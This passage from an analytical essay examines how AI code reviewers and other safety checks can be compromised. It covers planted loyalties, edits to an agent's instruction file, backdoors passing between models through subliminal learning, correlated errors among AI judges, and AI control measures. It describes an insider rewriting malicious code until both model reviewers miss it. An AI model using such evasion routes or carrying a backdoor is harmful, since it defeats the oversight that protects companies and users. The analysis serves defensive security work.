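| Five checks that use the same tool | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10⁵ | 5.0% |
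| Two checks that use the same tool, which a separate inspector has examined | 0.007 + 0.993 × 0.10² | 1.7% |

When checks share a tool, neither better detection nor more checks can bring the figure below 5%. In the last row, the company has the tool itself inspected instead. If the inspector is as fallible as the other checks, the probability that the tool is compromised and she misses it is 5% × 14.5%, or about 0.7%. The calculation assumes that the company repairs whatever she finds.

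The inspector's own tools may also be compromised, so a second inspector could check them, a third could check the second's, and so on. The second inspector lowers the chance of an undetected compromise from 0.73% to 0.53%, and an endless chain of inspectors would lower it to 0.52%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from compromises that an honest inspector would miss (5% × 10% = 0.5%), which checking her honesty would not reduce. A company therefore gains a lot from the first level of inspection, a little from the second and almost nothing from the rest.

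This holds only if the levels are separate. If one insider can corrupt the tool and everyone who inspects it, the risk stays at 5% however long the chain is. The model also treats attacks as random, whereas a real insider would look for one that both checks miss. The 2.1% is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast.

### When AI writes the code and reviews it

Companies increasingly use AI agents to both write and check code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 changes. It reviewed its own work, requested reviews from other agents, responded to their comments and often merged the change itself. People could review changes but did not have to. The team began with three engineers, who would each have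 had to read about 3,000 lines a day to check all the code.

Codex also wrote the tests, the build settings, the documentation and the definitions of the dashboards used to monitor the product. A loyalty planted in Codex could therefore have affected the code, its review and the dashboards people would check for problems. Lopopolo says the experiment depended on careful preparation and warns against assuming that it would work elsewhere without similar effort. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's production code, so the question of who reviews AI-written code also arises outside Lopopolo's team.

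The people who train an AI reviewer could subvert it, and so could anyone who can edit its standing instructions. In the OpenAI project, a file of about 100 lines listed where agents could find the rules for their work. Someone could add a line instructing agents to accept a certain kind of change. Two people could easily check a file that short, but they would also have to check the longer documents it points to. A second team could test the reviewer by submitting code with known flaws at random times and counting how often the reviewer approves it. As with the audit tool, this test would probably miss a reviewer that makes an exception for one person's code.

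Adding another copy of the same model helps little. In the illustrative model, two copies share the risk of compromise, and if they also miss the same attacks, 14.5% of attacks still get through. Different instructions make the copies differ somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping and measured the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The panel of 21 judges gave about as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges would, and a new set of instructions added less than a new family of models.

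### Traits that pass between related models

A newer model from the same company may not be independent either, because it may have picked up traits through subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2025 experiment with owls and lists of numbers to ten generations of models. Each new model was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers that its predecessor had written. In three chains, the first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%. Without this training, the base model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

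When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but a test of its internal activity still detected the trait. An auditor who saw only the models' answers would have cleared them. The chains may be unusually favourable, because the researchers chose two of the three starting models for the amount of usable data they produced. An owl preference is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which a backdoor passed between models in the same way.

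Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. In their experiments, the effect appeared only with LoRA, not when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt changed. However, Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs.

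An insider would be unwise to rely on such an unstable channel, but a company choosing reviewers has to allow for it. It should not count a model and the older model that wrote its training data as two independent checks. The two models also have more obvious things in common, such as their engineers and much of their data.

### Checking one developer's model with another's

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and have its employees use them to check one another's work. The proposal relies on Banerjee's point that a loyalty planted in one company's system is unlikely to exist in another's.

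Tests of how models make mistakes are discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For n judges with average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, where independent judges would have been expected to produce less than one such case. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the result, however.

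Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what a change of family achieves. If two checkers each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, both fail together with probability

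p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With one of their methods, pairing models from different families reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26. At the illustration's 14.5% failure rate, that would lower the joint failure rate from 6.6% to 5.3%, still well above the 2.1% for independent checks. The gain they measured was similarly small, with shared errors falling from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

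However, these experiments concern unintentional mistakes. A second developer's model should still protect well against a subverted reviewer, even if it does little about shared blind spots. Suppose that two developers' models miss the same 10% of attacks, but that no single act can compromise both. Both then fail with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05², or 10.2%, compared with 14.5% for two copies of one model. The improvement comes entirely from separating the risks of compromise.

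An insider could exploit the shared blind spots without corrupting the reviewer. She could privately test her malicious code on both models and rewrite it until neither flagged it. A company should therefore also use checks that work differently, such as review by a person who knows the system or a tool that follows fixed rules.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of the mistakes two models share, even when the tester doesn't know the right answers. For example, the tester separately asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and if both models do so, they share an error. The test misses a model that gets both answers backwards, because its answers don't contradict each other. It could also miss a reviewer that consistently approved its principal's code.

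### Where to stop

Independent checks are the most general answer to the regress, because they can cover judgements as well as exact comparisons. But independence is hard to confirm. Two teams may use the same scanner, get data from the same supplier or report to the same executive. A company would do better to list what its first two checks have in common before adding a third. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that dividing knowledge between teams can make the filters worse.

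Checking can also end with code small enough for people to inspect completely. Several people can read every line of a short program that compares two hashes, then build it with a compiler bootstrapped from a tiny, readable seed. This gives stronger assurance than any number of opaque tools, but only on questions with exact answers, such as whether the served weights match the approved file. No short program can decide whether a document is poisoned or a change to the training code is malicious. The hash comparison also still depends on a processor that nobody at the company has inspected.

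An outside party is the best protection against an executive who can overrule everyone inside, which is the main argument for embedded assessors. Outsiders can hold copies of the log, choose the test samples and keep the list of approved releases, but they can also be misled. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, argue that technical methods for verifying AI companies' claims depend on unexamined assumptions, which dishonest developers can exploit to win undeserved trust. For instance, a company might prove that it ran an agreed safety test on a particular model, and outsiders might wrongly assume that customers get the same model.

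The remaining option is to accept that a safeguard may fail and limit the harm. When OpenAI feared that its certificate had been stolen, it had new notarisations with that certificate blocked, so that Macs would refuse a thief's newly signed program unless the user overrode the protection. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar limits for AI models, an approach called *AI control*. A model's owners treat it as possibly compromised even after it has passed its tests, so they restrict it to narrow tasks, isolate it from other systems and monitor what it does. Pistillo and colleagues would add clear rules for when an organisation must withdraw a model's access.

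Limits help even when nobody has guessed what the attacker wants. A reviewing agent that can comment on code but not merge it cannot release a backdoor by itself. Releasing a new model to a few users first is less useful, since a backdoor can stay inactive until everyone has the model. Someone must maintain the limits, so an insider could subvert them too. But a rule that bars an agent from merging code is much easier to inspect than the agent itself.

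The drawback is slower development. Lopopolo estimates that the OpenAI team built its product in about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, and he argues that when agents work this fast, waiting for people takes a lot of time while corrections take little. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, which users notice and report, but a planted backdoor gives users nothing to report until somebody uses it.
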